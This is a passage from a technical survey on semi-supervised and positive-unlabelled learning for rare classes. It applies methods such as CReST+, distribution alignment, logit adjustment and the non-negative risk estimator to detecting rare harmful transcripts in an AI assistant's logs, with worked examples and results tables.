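Wei and colleagues tested the exponent on CIFAR-10. With the exponent at 0, which is ordinary self-training on all the pseudo-labels, further rounds brought no improvement. With it at 1, the classifier became biased towards the rare classes after the tenth round. Recall on the rarest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1%, but seven of the other nine classes got much worse and overall accuracy fell by 3 points.

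### Distribution alignment and CReST+

Distribution alignment adjusts the classifier's predictions before they become pseudo-labels. It compares the average prediction on unlabelled examples with a target class distribution, usually that of the labelled set. It then multiplies each predicted probability by the target share of that class divided by its average predicted share, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two classes, this is equivalent to

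aligned odds = predicted odds × (target odds / odds of the average prediction).

This looks like the odds correction for a balanced training set, except that it divides by the odds of the classifier's own average prediction.

With a good target, alignment can reduce contamination. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% but the classifier's average prediction is 1%. Aligning to 0.1% divides the odds by about ten, so a transcript that scored 0.95 now scores about 0.65 and no longer passes a 0.95 threshold.

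CReST+ adds alignment to CReST, with a target that changes from round to round. To set the target, it raises each class's share of the labelled data to a power t and rescales the results to sum to 1. At t = 1 the target is the labelled distribution, and at t = 0 all classes have equal shares. Wei and colleagues started t at 1, which kept the early pseudo-labels precise, and lowered it to 0.5 over six rounds. Holding t at 0.5 throughout gave the best result after one round but no gains after that, because the flatter target made more of the rare-class pseudo-labels wrong.

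On a log with a prevalence of 0.1%, this schedule would set the target share of harmful transcripts at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% and finally 3.1%. In a log of one million transcripts, the last target implies about 31,000 harmful transcripts, although only 1,000 are harmful. If the classifier labelled 31,000 as harmful, its precision could not exceed about 3%. A developer who uses alignment on a log should therefore probably leave t at 1.

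The table shows accuracy on the balanced CIFAR-10 test set, with labels for 10% of the training images.

| Method | Imbalance ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 80.1% | 67.3% | 59.7% |
| FixMatch with alignment, t = 1 | 80.2% | 69.7% | 62.0% |
| FixMatch with alignment, t = 0.5 | 82.4% | 73.6% | 63.7% |
| CReST | 83.2% | 74.8% | 63.4% |
| CReST+ | 84.2% | 78.1% | 67.7% |

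Both versions of CReST helped most at an imbalance ratio of 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that the rare classes had too few training examples at 200. At that ratio, the smallest class had 25 images, and two or three of them had labels.

Nearly all the improvement came from the rarer classes. In one run at a ratio of 100, recall on the rarest class rose from 7.2% with FixMatch to 47.9% with CReST and 70.8% with CReST+. Recall on the most common class fell from 98.7% to 97.7% and then 93.8%. This is an excellent trade when every class counts equally, but in the million-transcript log, a 4.9-point fall in recall on negatives would add about 49,000 false positives.

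The larger collection, ImageNet127, groups the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs into 127. Its imbalance ratio is 286, with 277,601 training images of mammals and 969 of butterflies. With labels for 10% of the images, average recall across classes was 65.8% for FixMatch, 67.7% for CReST and 73.7% for CReST+ after three rounds. A classifier trained on all the labels reached 75.8%.

### The conflict with a balanced labelled set

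CReST assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples have roughly the same class distribution. A developer who starts with 50 positives and 50 negatives breaks this assumption on purpose. N₁ and N₂ are then equal in the sampling rule, so both shares are 1 and CReST keeps every pseudo-negative. This makes it the same as the ordinary self-training that brought no improvement in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

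Distribution alignment does active damage. With a balanced subset, its target is 50%. Suppose the classifier's average prediction on the log is 0.1%, which is correct, and it gives one transcript a 1% probability of harm. Alignment calculates

- harmful: 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.001 = 5
- harmless: 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.999 = 0.4955

and then rescales, so the probability of harm becomes 5 / 5.4955, or 91%. Any transcript that originally scored above about 1.9% would now pass a threshold of 0.95 and become a pseudo-positive.

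Methods that rely more heavily on the labelled data have the same problem. *RBMatch* (2026), which finds buildings in images, fixes its class proportions to match the labelled images in order to prevent "self-reinforcing drift". This is sensible when the labelled images are representative, but if the labelled set is balanced and the log is not, the proportions will be wrong throughout training.

The assumed prevalence must therefore come from outside the balanced subset. The developer can replace N₂/N₁ in the sampling rule with the estimated odds of harm in the log, and use the same estimate as the target for alignment. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) tested a version of this on images. It first estimated the class distribution of the unlabelled data, then supplied that fixed estimate to two existing methods, and both improved.

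A poor estimate of the odds of harm affects the sampling rule less than it affects alignment. With an exponent of 1/3, a tenfold error in the estimate causes a 2.2-fold change in the share of pseudo-negatives kept. In alignment, the same error changes every transcript's odds tenfold.

### Other ways to rebalance

**Class-specific thresholds.** A single confidence threshold tends to admit mostly common-class pseudo-labels. Guo and Li (2022) therefore optimise a separate threshold for each class, as Wang and colleagues report in their paper on bias adaptive classifiers. Rare classes usually get a lower threshold. But a developer who trained on a balanced subset would often need a higher threshold for the harmful class, because the classifier's harm scores would be much too high for the log, where harm is rare.

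**Correcting pseudo-labels to match a distribution.** DARP (Kim et al., 2020) solves an optimisation problem to adjust the pseudo-labels so that together they match an estimated class distribution while staying close to their original values. If the harm scores in a log summed to 1,500 positives but the estimate was 1,000, DARP would lower some scores until the total matched. Wei and colleagues compared DARP with their own method, CReST+, on the datasets from the DARP paper, where a third of the images had labels. At a class imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy was 71.5% for FixMatch, 75.5% with DARP and 77.4% with CReST+. DARP can correct the total without identifying the right transcripts, so a log could end up with 1,000 pseudo-positives that are mostly harmless.

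**A separate balanced head.** ABC (Lee and colleagues, 2021) adds a second classification head to the network. The original head trains on the data as they come, and the second trains on examples resampled to balance the classes. The second head makes the final predictions, so the shared network can learn from all the negatives without the class imbalance skewing those predictions. On a log, the second head would score transcripts as if half were harmful, so its scores would still need the odds correction. Wang and colleagues' own method also adds a component, which absorbs the effects of imbalance during training and which the developer removes afterwards. The method tunes this component on balanced batches of labelled examples, which a balanced initial subset would provide directly.

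**Logit adjustment.** A logit is a classifier's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability. During training, logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to that class's logit. If 0.1% of the training data are positives, this lowers the log odds of harm by 6.9. The network then doesn't have to learn that harm is rare, and its scores without the added term are suited to equally common classes. A developer can also adjust the scores after ordinary training. Wei and colleagues did this with FixMatch at a ratio of 100 and raised accuracy from 67.3% to 70.4%. The same step raised CReST+ from 78.1% to 81.2%, the best result in their comparison.

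**Weighting predictions.** *CRMSP* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts information such as names and amounts from documents. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that falls as the class becomes more common, then applies a fixed threshold. One suggested weight is 1 − x/T, where x is the class's average predicted share on labelled data and T is a setting. With T = 1, classes that make up 1% and 10% of the data get weights of 0.99 and 0.90, a mild adjustment. A formula that works well with dozens of classes can be far too strong with two. If the two classes make up 0.1% and 99.9% of the data, the weights are 0.999 and 0.001, and a transcript's 1% probability of harm would again rise to 91%, this time because the labelled set did reflect the true prevalence.

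### Methods for unknown distributions

Several newer methods allow the labelled and unlabelled data to have different class distributions. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han et al., 2025) describes three. ACR estimates the unlabelled distribution, compares it with a few preset ones and adjusts the logits accordingly. CPE trains several classifiers, each suited to a different distribution. SimPro estimates the distribution from the number of confident pseudo-labels in each class, so confident but wrong pseudo-labels distort the estimate.

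Hou and colleagues' method, CPG, avoids estimating the distribution of the unlabelled data. It first trains for thirty passes mainly on the labelled examples. It then accepts a pseudo-label only if the classifier gives the lightly and heavily altered copies of an example the same class, with confidence above a threshold for both. A vote across training steps settles conflicts. CPG adds the accepted examples to the labelled set and uses the class counts of the enlarged set for logit adjustment. The developer knows these counts regardless of how common harmful outputs are in the log.

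This suits a balanced initial subset better than CReST does, because the first adjustment would use class shares of 50% and 50%, which match the training data. Contamination is still a danger because logit adjustment produces scores that assume the classes are equally common, so a confidence threshold of 0.95 would still admit many harmless transcripts from a log. Predictions on the altered copies would have to differ for most of these transcripts to keep them out.

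The table shows average accuracy in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The unlabelled data in these experiments had the same distribution as the labelled data, the reverse distribution or an arbitrary one. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and SVHN contains house numbers. CDMAD is another method for mismatched distributions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ratios 100–200 | CIFAR-100, ratios 10–20 | Food-101, ratios 10–15 | SVHN, ratio 100 |
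|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.3% | 44.2% | 20.4% | 90.0% |
| ACR | 59.2% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 88.2% |
| SimPro | 61.7% | 39.9% | 17.6% | 88.4% |
| CDMAD | 61.0% | 31.4% | 10.6% | 83.7% |
| CPG | 76.4% | 47.3% | 23.7% | 94.1% |

CPG performed best on all four collections, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. The three older methods, although designed for imbalanced data, did worse than plain FixMatch on three of the four. The test conditions may partly explain this, since Hou and colleagues ran ACR without its preset distributions and compared all the methods in a common codebase. Still, a rebalancing method may not beat ordinary self-training on new data.

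CReST+ also performed worse than FixMatch in a later test on CIFAR-10 with nine labelled images in the smallest class (Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*).

| Imbalance ratio | Images with labels | FixMatch | With DARP | With CReST+ | With proportion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
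| 20 | 4% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 74.5% | 74.3% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| 100 | 20% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

CReST+ lowered accuracy in the two settings with the fewest labels, which are most like a developer's situation. Proportion loss, which Akiba and colleagues propose, improved on FixMatch in all four settings. It adds a penalty when the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled examples differs from the class proportions of the labelled set.

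Setting target class proportions for each batch works poorly when harms are rare, because many batches contain none. Akiba and colleagues used 448 unlabelled images per batch. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 64% of such batches would contain no positives. One variant of the method allows for this by drawing each batch's target at random from the proportions that a batch of that size might have, but the target still doesn't depend on whether that batch contains a harmful transcript. Akiba and colleagues warn that small batches and mismatched distributions may reduce the benefit.

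They also left out settings with fewer labelled examples of the rare classes, because all the methods failed there. The first row of the table used only about 370 labels for training, but they chose the best version of each classifier using 5,000 labelled validation images, which a team with so few expert labels would not have.

### Two studies of text

*Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lovitt, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sorts posts from a Reddit forum into four levels of suicide risk, using 500 labelled posts and 1,500 unlabelled ones. The rarest level, a past suicide attempt, has 41 labelled posts and the most common has 190, an imbalance ratio of about 5.

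With a single confidence threshold, nearly all the accepted pseudo-labels came from the largest class. Lovitt and colleagues instead took the most confident 25% within each predicted class and repeated this until fewer than 200 posts remained. Five classifiers, each trained on a different part of the labelled data, then voted on every pseudo-label. Two annotators checked the 444 posts on which the vote was not unanimous and found that 64.6% of those pseudo-labels were correct.

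| Training data | F1, past attempts | Macro-F1, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labelled posts | 0.467 | 0.599 |
| Plus 1,500 pseudo-labels | 0.589 | 0.701 |
| Plus 1,500 pseudo-labels, 444 of them checked | 0.720 | 0.745 |

The gains are probably overstated. Lovitt and colleagues trained each of the five voting classifiers on most of the labelled posts, then tested the final classifier on those same posts, so the pseudo-labels could contain information about the test labels. Each test fold also had only about eight posts about past attempts, and the F1 of 0.589 had a standard deviation of 0.235 across folds. The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.746 on 100 separate posts, placing fourth among 21 teams in a competition, but that test did not include a version trained without pseudo-labels.

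Having people check the pseudo-labels improved F1 on the rarest class by 0.131, slightly more than the pseudo-labels themselves did. The checkers had to read nearly as many posts as the original labelled set contained.

The other study, *Who Shapes Brazil's Vaccine Debate?* (de Oliveira, Silva and colleagues, 2026), had a far larger unlabelled collection. It classified attitudes to vaccination in Brazilian YouTube comments, using 3,476 labelled comments and more than 1.3 million unlabelled ones. Of the labelled comments, 295 favoured vaccination, 446 opposed it and 2,735 were inconclusive, so the largest class was about nine times the size of the smallest.

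Their first classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, had low precision on the smaller classes, at 0.51 for favourable comments and 0.63 for opposed ones. They selected pseudo-labels by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is lowest when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. The number they took from each class was inversely proportional to that class's frequency in the labelled set, which gave 1,133 favourable, 749 opposed and 122 inconclusive comments. The lowest confidence score among the selected favourable comments was 0.9995.

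After one round of retraining, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.91 on favourable comments and from 0.67 to 0.88 on opposed ones. These would be remarkable gains from 2,004 pseudo-labels, but it is unclear from the paper whether the test folds also included pseudo-labelled comments. Pseudo-labelled comments make up 79% of the favourable comments and 63% of the opposed ones in the enlarged dataset.

If the test folds came from the enlarged dataset, and the new classifier reproduced every pseudo-label but was no better than the old one on comments that people had labelled, recall would appear to rise from 0.66 to 0.93 on favourable comments and from 0.71 to 0.89 on opposed ones. These values are close to the reported 0.91 and 0.89. This doesn't prove that the test was contaminated, but the published figures are consistent with self-training having achieved very little. De Oliveira and colleagues recommend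 a manual audit to check for drift.

Both studies classify what people wrote about themselves or their opinions, usually in a short post. Neither study classifies an assistant's reply in the context of a conversation.

### How rare were the rare classes?

If 0.1% of the outputs in a log are harmful, the imbalance ratio is 999. The highest ratios in these studies were 5 and 9 for text, 250 in one of Hou and colleagues' image experiments, and 286 for ImageNet127.

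The image benchmarks are more relevant than the ratio alone suggests, because they have many classes and a single class can be a very small share of the data. Butterflies make up about 0.08% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, slightly less than the share of harmful transcripts in the example log. But butterflies are easy to recognise, and 10% of them is still about 97 labelled examples. Average recall also hides the errors that matter most here. If the classifier had called 1% of the mammals butterflies, it would have made 2,776 mistakes, almost three times the number of real butterflies, but mammal recall would have fallen by only one point and the average over 127 classes by less than 0.01 points.

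### When pseudo-positives are not precise

CReST keeps every pseudo-positive, including the wrong ones. In the earlier contamination example, a threshold flagged 500 harmful transcripts and 999 harmless ones. Keeping all of these and a tenth of the pseudo-negatives raises the share of wrong pseudo-positives in the training data from 0.1% to about 1%. Weighting the classes equally then raises their share of the total training weight to a third, because pseudo-positives carry half of the weight and two thirds of them are wrong.

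Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, derived a formula for how many pseudo-labels a classifier produces when the scores in each of two classes follow a normal distribution. For the rare class, it can be written as

share of pseudo-positives = πΦ((d − c + Δ)/s₁) + (1 − π)Φ((−d − c + Δ)/s₀).

Here π is the prevalence, d is half the distance between the class centres, and s₁ and s₀ are the spreads of positives and negatives. c is the extra margin that the confidence threshold requires, and Δ is a logit adjustment towards the harmful class. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term represents correct pseudo-positives, and the second represents wrong ones.

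Suppose d is 2, c is 1 and both spreads are 1. In the million-transcript log, the adjustment then has these effects:

| Adjustment in favour of harm, Δ | Correct pseudo-positives | Wrong pseudo-positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 500 | 32 | 94% |
| 0 | 841 | 1,349 | 38% |
| +1 | 977 | 22,727 | 4% |

Favouring the rare class finds 136 more positives but also mislabels more than 21,000 more negatives as positive. Adjusting in the opposite direction loses 341 positives but makes the pseudo-labels precise enough to use. On a log like this, the developer should adjust against the rare class, even though the image methods try to help it.

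Tian and colleagues, working with images, argue instead that many methods waste data by avoiding rare-class pseudo-labels, and that a classifier can learn even from noisy ones if each class forms a connected, well-separated group. Their method sends extra rare-class pseudo-labels to an additional head, which influences the shared features but doesn't make the final predictions, so wrong labels do less damage. But rare harms may not form such groups, and the features seem unlikely to benefit when 96% of the extra labels are wrong.

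*RBMatch* is more cautious and gives extra weight only to high-confidence rare-class pseudo-labels. This works if confident predictions are usually right, which experts can check on a sample of pseudo-positives before each round. If most of the sample is wrong, the confidence threshold should be raised before any rebalancing. Discarding pseudo-negatives is safer than giving pseudo-positives extra weight, because few pseudo-negatives are wrong and the log has far more of them than training needs.

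## What can be done when the rate of harm is unknown?

Correcting a classifier's scores and setting targets for its pseudo-labels both require knowing the prevalence of harm in the log. A balanced initial subset doesn't reflect that prevalence, and counting positives in a random sample takes too many expert labels. Some methods estimate prevalence from the classifier's output on the whole log, which needs fewer expert labels. Others train on known positives and unlabelled transcripts, and account for the fact that some of the unlabelled transcripts are also positive. Both kinds of method rely on assumptions that are hard to satisfy when harm is rare.

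### Estimating prevalence from the share flagged

With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, a classifier flags a share q = rπ + f(1 − π) of the whole log. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the million-transcript log, the classifier had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and it flagged 1.089% of transcripts. The formula gives a rate of harm of 0.089 / 89, or 0.1%, which is correct.

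But nearly all the flags are false positives, so q − f is a small difference between two similar numbers. Suppose the classifier flags 1.05% of another log and its recall is again 90%. The estimate then depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Positives per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96% | 0.101% | 1,011 |
| 1.00% | 0.056% | 562 |
| 1.04% | 0.011% | 112 |
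| 1.06% | Below zero | Impossible |

A change in the false positive rate from 1.00% to 1.04% cuts the estimated rate of harm to a fifth. Experts would have to label about 3.8 million random negatives to measure a false positive rate near 1% to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence.

A stricter threshold makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is 0.0056%, so that 90% of flags are correct. A developer who assumed a false-positive rate of zero would estimate a prevalence of 0.111%, and one who assumed twice the true rate would estimate 0.089%. Recall then becomes the main uncertainty, because assuming 25% instead of 50% doubles the estimate. Measuring recall on positives found by keyword search will probably overstate it, since these tend to be easy to recognise,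 and the prevalence estimate will then be too low.

### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation is a general statistical method for data with missing values, which here are the labels. It uses all the classifier's scores instead of a single threshold:

1. Guess the prevalence.
2. Use the odds formula to correct every transcript's score to that prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the log, and take the average as the new guess.
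4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose that a classifier trained on a balanced set gives only two scores, 0.989 to flagged transcripts and 0.092 to all others. These scores match 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the first guess at the prevalence in the million-transcript log is 1%, the corrected probabilities are 48% for flagged transcripts and 0.1% for the rest. Their average across the log, 0.62%, becomes the next guess. The guesses after that are 0.45% and 0.36%, and they settle at 0.1%. With only two scores, the result always matches the basic formula, provided that the formula gives a prevalence between 0% and 100%.

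Like the odds formula it uses, the method assumes that each class looks the same in the labelled set as in the log. If well-handled conversations about surveillance are more common in the log than among the labelled negatives, the method will count some of them as harm. In the example with 1.05% flagged, suppose the false-positive rate is 1.00% in the labelled set but 1.04% in the log. The method would settle on a prevalence of 0.056%, five times the true value, and more rounds would not reduce the error.

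### Learning from positives and unlabelled transcripts

Both estimates need labelled negatives to measure how often the classifier flags harmless transcripts. Positive-unlabelled learning needs only known positives and unlabelled data. It suits problems such as card fraud, where a bank learns of some frauds from complaints but can't assume all its other transactions are legitimate.

The simplest approach treats every unlabelled transcript as negative. If experts have found 50 of the 1,000 positives in the log, the other 950 are labelled harmless in training. Among transcripts that clearly confirm a delusion, 19 in 20 would then have the wrong label. A classifier that fitted these labels well would give such transcripts a score of about 0.05, far below a threshold of 0.95.

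Elkan and Noto published a correction for this in 2008. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning*, explain that it assumes the known positives are a random selection of all positives. Every positive then has the same chance c of being a known one, whatever its content. A transcript can be a known positive only if it is harmful, so

probability of being a known positive = c × probability of harm.

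The developer trains a classifier to predict which transcripts are known positives, then divides its scores by c, the share of harmful transcripts that are known positives. Here c is 50/1,000, or 5%, so a score of 4% becomes an 80% probability of harm. Known positives make up 0.005% of the log, and dividing this by c gives a prevalence of 0.1%.

One way to estimate c is to average the scores of known positives kept out of training. This works if every positive is unambiguous, with a probability of harm of 1 and therefore a score of c. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) calls that assumption unrealistic. If the average probability of harm among positives were 80%, the scores would average 4%, and the prevalence estimate would be 0.125%.

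Like the odds correction, dividing by a constant leaves the order of the transcripts unchanged.

### The non-negative risk estimator

Kiryo and colleagues use the unlabelled data to estimate the loss on negatives. The log is a mixture of positives and negatives, and the known positives show what the positive part looks like. Subtracting that part leaves the negatives:

loss on negatives = U₋ − πP₋.

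U₋ is the average loss over the log when every transcript is labelled "harmless", and P₋ is the average loss over the known positives when they are given the same label. If each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, U₋ is the share of the log that the classifier flags, which is 1.089% for the usual classifier. P₋ is the share of positives it flags, which is 90%, so πP₋ is 0.09%. Subtracting πP₋ from U₋ gives 0.999%, or 9,990 false positives per million transcripts, which is correct even though nobody has labelled a negative.

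Adding the loss on positives, πP₊, gives an estimate of the total loss. But a flexible classifier can lower this estimate by memorising the known positives. If it flags all 50 known positives, which are separate from the log, and nothing in the log, then U₋ is zero and πP₋ is 0.1%. Subtracting gives an estimate of −1,000 false positives per million. The total is then lower than that of a perfect classifier, so training favours memorisation. With some loss functions, the total can fall without limit.

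The non-negative estimator stops the estimated loss on negatives from falling below zero:

total loss = πP₊ + max{0, U₋ − πP₋}.

| Classifier | Total without the bound | Total with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 1.009% | 1.009% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% |
| Flags only the memorised positives | −0.1% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the bound, memorisation no longer beats perfect classification, although the two still tie. Kiryo and colleagues' training algorithm goes further than the bound by adjusting the classifier to raise the estimated loss on negatives when it falls below zero in a batch.

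They tested this on four datasets with 1,000 known positives in each. The neural networks overfitted on all four without the bound, but not with it. The bounded version also beat supervised training with a limited number of negatives on three datasets and matched it on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts. Positives made up 40% to 50% of every dataset.

*Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Li, Dai and colleagues) argues that training with this lower bound of zero drives the estimated loss on negatives towards zero, which leaves unequal error rates in the two classes. Its method uses the loss on positives as the lower bound instead and pushes the two losses to be equal. Equal error rates would be a poor goal for a log in which harm is rare. If both rates were 10% in a log of 1,000,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier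 would flag 99,900 harmless transcripts to find 900 harmful ones.

### Where the prevalence comes from

The non-negative estimator needs the prevalence, π, as an input and can't learn it during training. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that if π is free to vary, setting it to 1 and labelling everything harmful brings the loss to zero. The paper concludes that without some negatives for validation, a developer has to estimate the prevalence before training.

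Known positives can help estimate the prevalence of harm. Suppose 60% of them contain the word "CONFIRMED", which appears in 0.09% of the transcripts in the log. If the known positives are typical, prevalence is at most 0.09% / 60%, or 0.15%. It is 0.15% if every transcript with the word is harmful, and 0.1% if a third of them are harmless. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) fits the whole distribution of positives to the unlabelled data instead of relying on a single word, and adds a penalty to cancel the error that comes from having no labelled negatives.

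Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* that estimating prevalence first and then training a classifier ignores the error in the estimate. Their method alternates between estimating prevalence and training the classifier so that each can improve the other, but a biased set of known positives would still affect both.

### Positives from a keyword search

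A keyword search doesn't select positives at random, so it violates the assumption behind most of these methods. Take the version of the log with 600 positives about spying, 300 about secret messages and 100 about imaginary discoveries. Suppose the search finds 45 spying cases, 5 secret-message cases and no discoveries. The overall share found is still 5%, but the chance of being found now depends on the kind of harm:

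| Kind of harm | Share found | Score of a clear case after dividing by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | 7.5% | 150% |
| Secret messages | 1.7% | 33% |
| Imaginary discoveries | 0% | 0% |

The ranking is now wrong too, because equally harmful transcripts get different scores. Most of the known positives are about spying, so a developer who estimated c from them would get about 6.9% instead of 5%. The developer would then estimate the prevalence at 0.072%, or 723 positives instead of 1,000.

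The non-negative estimator fails in a similar way. It subtracts only positives that resemble the known ones, so the discovery cases remain among the supposed negatives and training lowers their scores.

*Dist-PU* (2022) names two methods that relax the assumption. PUSB requires only that transcripts more likely to be harmful are also more likely to be among the known positives. A keyword search can break this weaker assumption too, by missing a blatant case that lacks the keywords. aPU allows the known positives to differ from the other positives in arbitrary ways.

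### When positives are very rare

Training with the non-negative estimator can also lead to a classifier that calls everything harmless, because such a classifier has a low loss. In the table of losses, its total loss is 0.1%, about a tenth of the loss of the classifier with 90% recall.

Su, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Imbalanced Data*, note that adding copies of the positives doesn't help, because the estimator multiplies their average loss by the small prevalence anyway. They change the weights so that the loss matches what the classifier would incur on balanced data:

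total loss = ½P₊ + [½ / (1 − π)] × max{0, U₋ − πP₋}.

With these weights, flagging nothing gives a loss of 50%, and the classifier with 90% recall has a loss of 5.5%. Increasing only the weight on positives would not have the same effect, because the unlabelled data would still contain the original mixture and the loss would no longer correspond to any rebalanced version of it. Scores from a classifier trained with these weights need the same odds correction as scores from one trained on a balanced set.

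Su and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, using each of the ten classes in turn as the positives and the other nine as negatives. Prevalence was 10%, and there were 1,000 known positives. The method had the best F1 on most of the ten datasets.

Dorigatti, Schweisthal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Imbalanced Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Self-supervision*, used slightly more imbalanced data, with 11 negatives per positive. They trained an image network without labels, then froze it and used the reweighted loss to train a linear classifier on its features. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, this cut the error rate by 45% compared with the previous best method, using a fifth as many known positives. A developer could do the same with a frozen language model.

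A larger log can't make up for a shortage of known positives. The theoretical limit on the error shrinks with 1/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ, where n₊ is the number of known positives and nᵤ the number of unlabelled examples. With 50 positives and a million transcripts, these terms are 0.141 and 0.001. A hundred times more transcripts would reduce the sum by less than 1%, while having 200 positives would roughly halve it.

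Jiang and colleagues tested much rarer positives. One of their datasets has 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions (0.17%). Another records faults in Scania trucks, with a prevalence of 2.3%. The researchers revealed the labels of half the positives in the training data and measured AUC.

| Method | How it treats unlabelled examples | Card fraud | Truck faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbTagging | Labels them at random, according to their neighbours | 0.976 | 0.992 |
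| BaggingPU | Treats a different random sample as negative for each of 50 classifiers | 0.968 | 0.988 |
| Elkan and Noto | Applies the constant correction | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Non-negative estimator | Subtracts the positives' share of the loss | 0.892 | 0.923 |

In ProbTagging, Jiang and colleagues' own method, a transcript with 4 known positives among its 20 nearest neighbours would have a 20% chance of being labelled harmful. The method repeats this labelling to make 50 training sets and averages the resulting classifiers. Transcripts that are nearest neighbours might share a topic rather than a harm.

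The non-negative estimator did poorly even though Jiang and colleagues gave it the true prevalence. They attribute this to rare positives contributing little to the loss. But they used its published neural networks, while the other methods in the table used decision trees, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap. Their work also predates the reweighted version published by Su and colleagues.

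BaggingPU's good result makes sense at this prevalence, because a random sample of unlabelled transactions contains almost no fraud. A developer looking for rare harm likewise has enough negatives but too few positives, and positive-unlabelled learning doesn't supply more positives.

The most realistic test used three sets of about 1.37 million bank customers, each with around 5,000 known positives. Jiang and colleagues scored the methods by the area under the lift curve, which plots recall on known positives against the share of the data flagged. No method did well. The best scores were 0.60 to 0.61, compared with about 0.5 for chance.

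This measure can be computed without labelled negatives or the prevalence. On the fraud and truck data, it ranked all six tested methods in the same order as AUC. A developer could use it to choose between classifiers, provided that the held-out known positives are representative of the rest of the positives.

### Learning from two unlabelled sets

A classifier can learn from two unlabelled sets if one has a larger share of positives and the developer knows both shares. The developer could use flagged and unflagged transcripts as the two sets. In the million-transcript log, 8.26% of flagged transcripts are positives, compared with 0.01% of the rest.

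Suppose a phrase appears in 11.2% of flagged transcripts and 5.0% of unflagged ones. Each figure is a mixture of the phrase's rates among positives and negatives, which gives two equations with two unknowns. The solution for positives is

rate among positives = 12.1 × rate in flagged − 11.1 × rate in unflagged,

or about 80%. The rate among negatives is about 5%. Training applies the same algebra to the classifier's losses. The large multipliers are a weakness, since an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the result by 12 points.

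The algebra also assumes that positives look the same in both sets, and that negatives do too. Flagged traffic violates this assumption because a classifier flags the positives that are easiest to recognise and the negatives that look most like them. Traffic from two products might come closer to meeting it if their users and conversations were otherwise similar.

### Self Iterative Label Refinement

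Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, combine this approach with self-training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a language model a description of the task and a few labelled examples, and have it label the whole unlabelled collection.
2. Split the collection into pseudo-positives and pseudo-negatives, and estimate the share of true positives in each.
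3. Train a classifier on the two sets, using the estimated shares to allow for wrong labels.
4. Relabel the whole collection with this classifier, then repeat steps 2 to 4.

The loss in step 3 contains subtractions, so it can become negative and encourage overfitting, as in positive-unlabelled learning. Asano and colleagues turn negative values into small positive penalties. Their procedure also reconsiders every pseudo-label in each round, unlike the standard self-training loop, so it can correct early mistakes.

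They tested it on six tasks: fake news, Romanian satire, the safety of model responses, sentiment in posts about COVID-19, patents on green plastics, and whether molecules bind to a COVID-19 protein. In one version they supplied the true class shares, and in another they estimated the shares from 50 labelled examples. They report that the method consistently beat the language model's initial labels. On the three hardest tasks, both versions also beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 when those models revised their own answers over five rounds.

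The safety task, classifying responses to questions as safe or dangerous, is the closest to finding harmful outputs. But its positive class is the safe responses, and Asano and colleagues count it among their three easier tasks. Positives made up 48% to 53% of every dataset, so none of the results involves a rare class.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, 50 labels would not be enough to estimate the share of positives in each set. A random 50 from the flagged transcripts would contain about four positives, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. A random 50 from the unflagged transcripts would almost certainly contain none. The theory also requires the pseudo-positives and pseudo-negatives to contain the same kinds of positives and negatives, which they don't because a classifier's decisions determine which transcripts go in each set.

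### What happens if the assumed prevalence is wrong?

Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative estimator with assumed prevalences between 80% and 120% of the true value. On handwritten digits, larger errors led to worse results, and underestimates worsened results more than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a slight overestimate often did as well as the true value or better. An assumed prevalence 10% too high gave the best result on two of them, and 20% too high was best on the third, CIFAR-10. They suggest that a higher assumed prevalence makes the bound take effect more often and so reduces overfitting.

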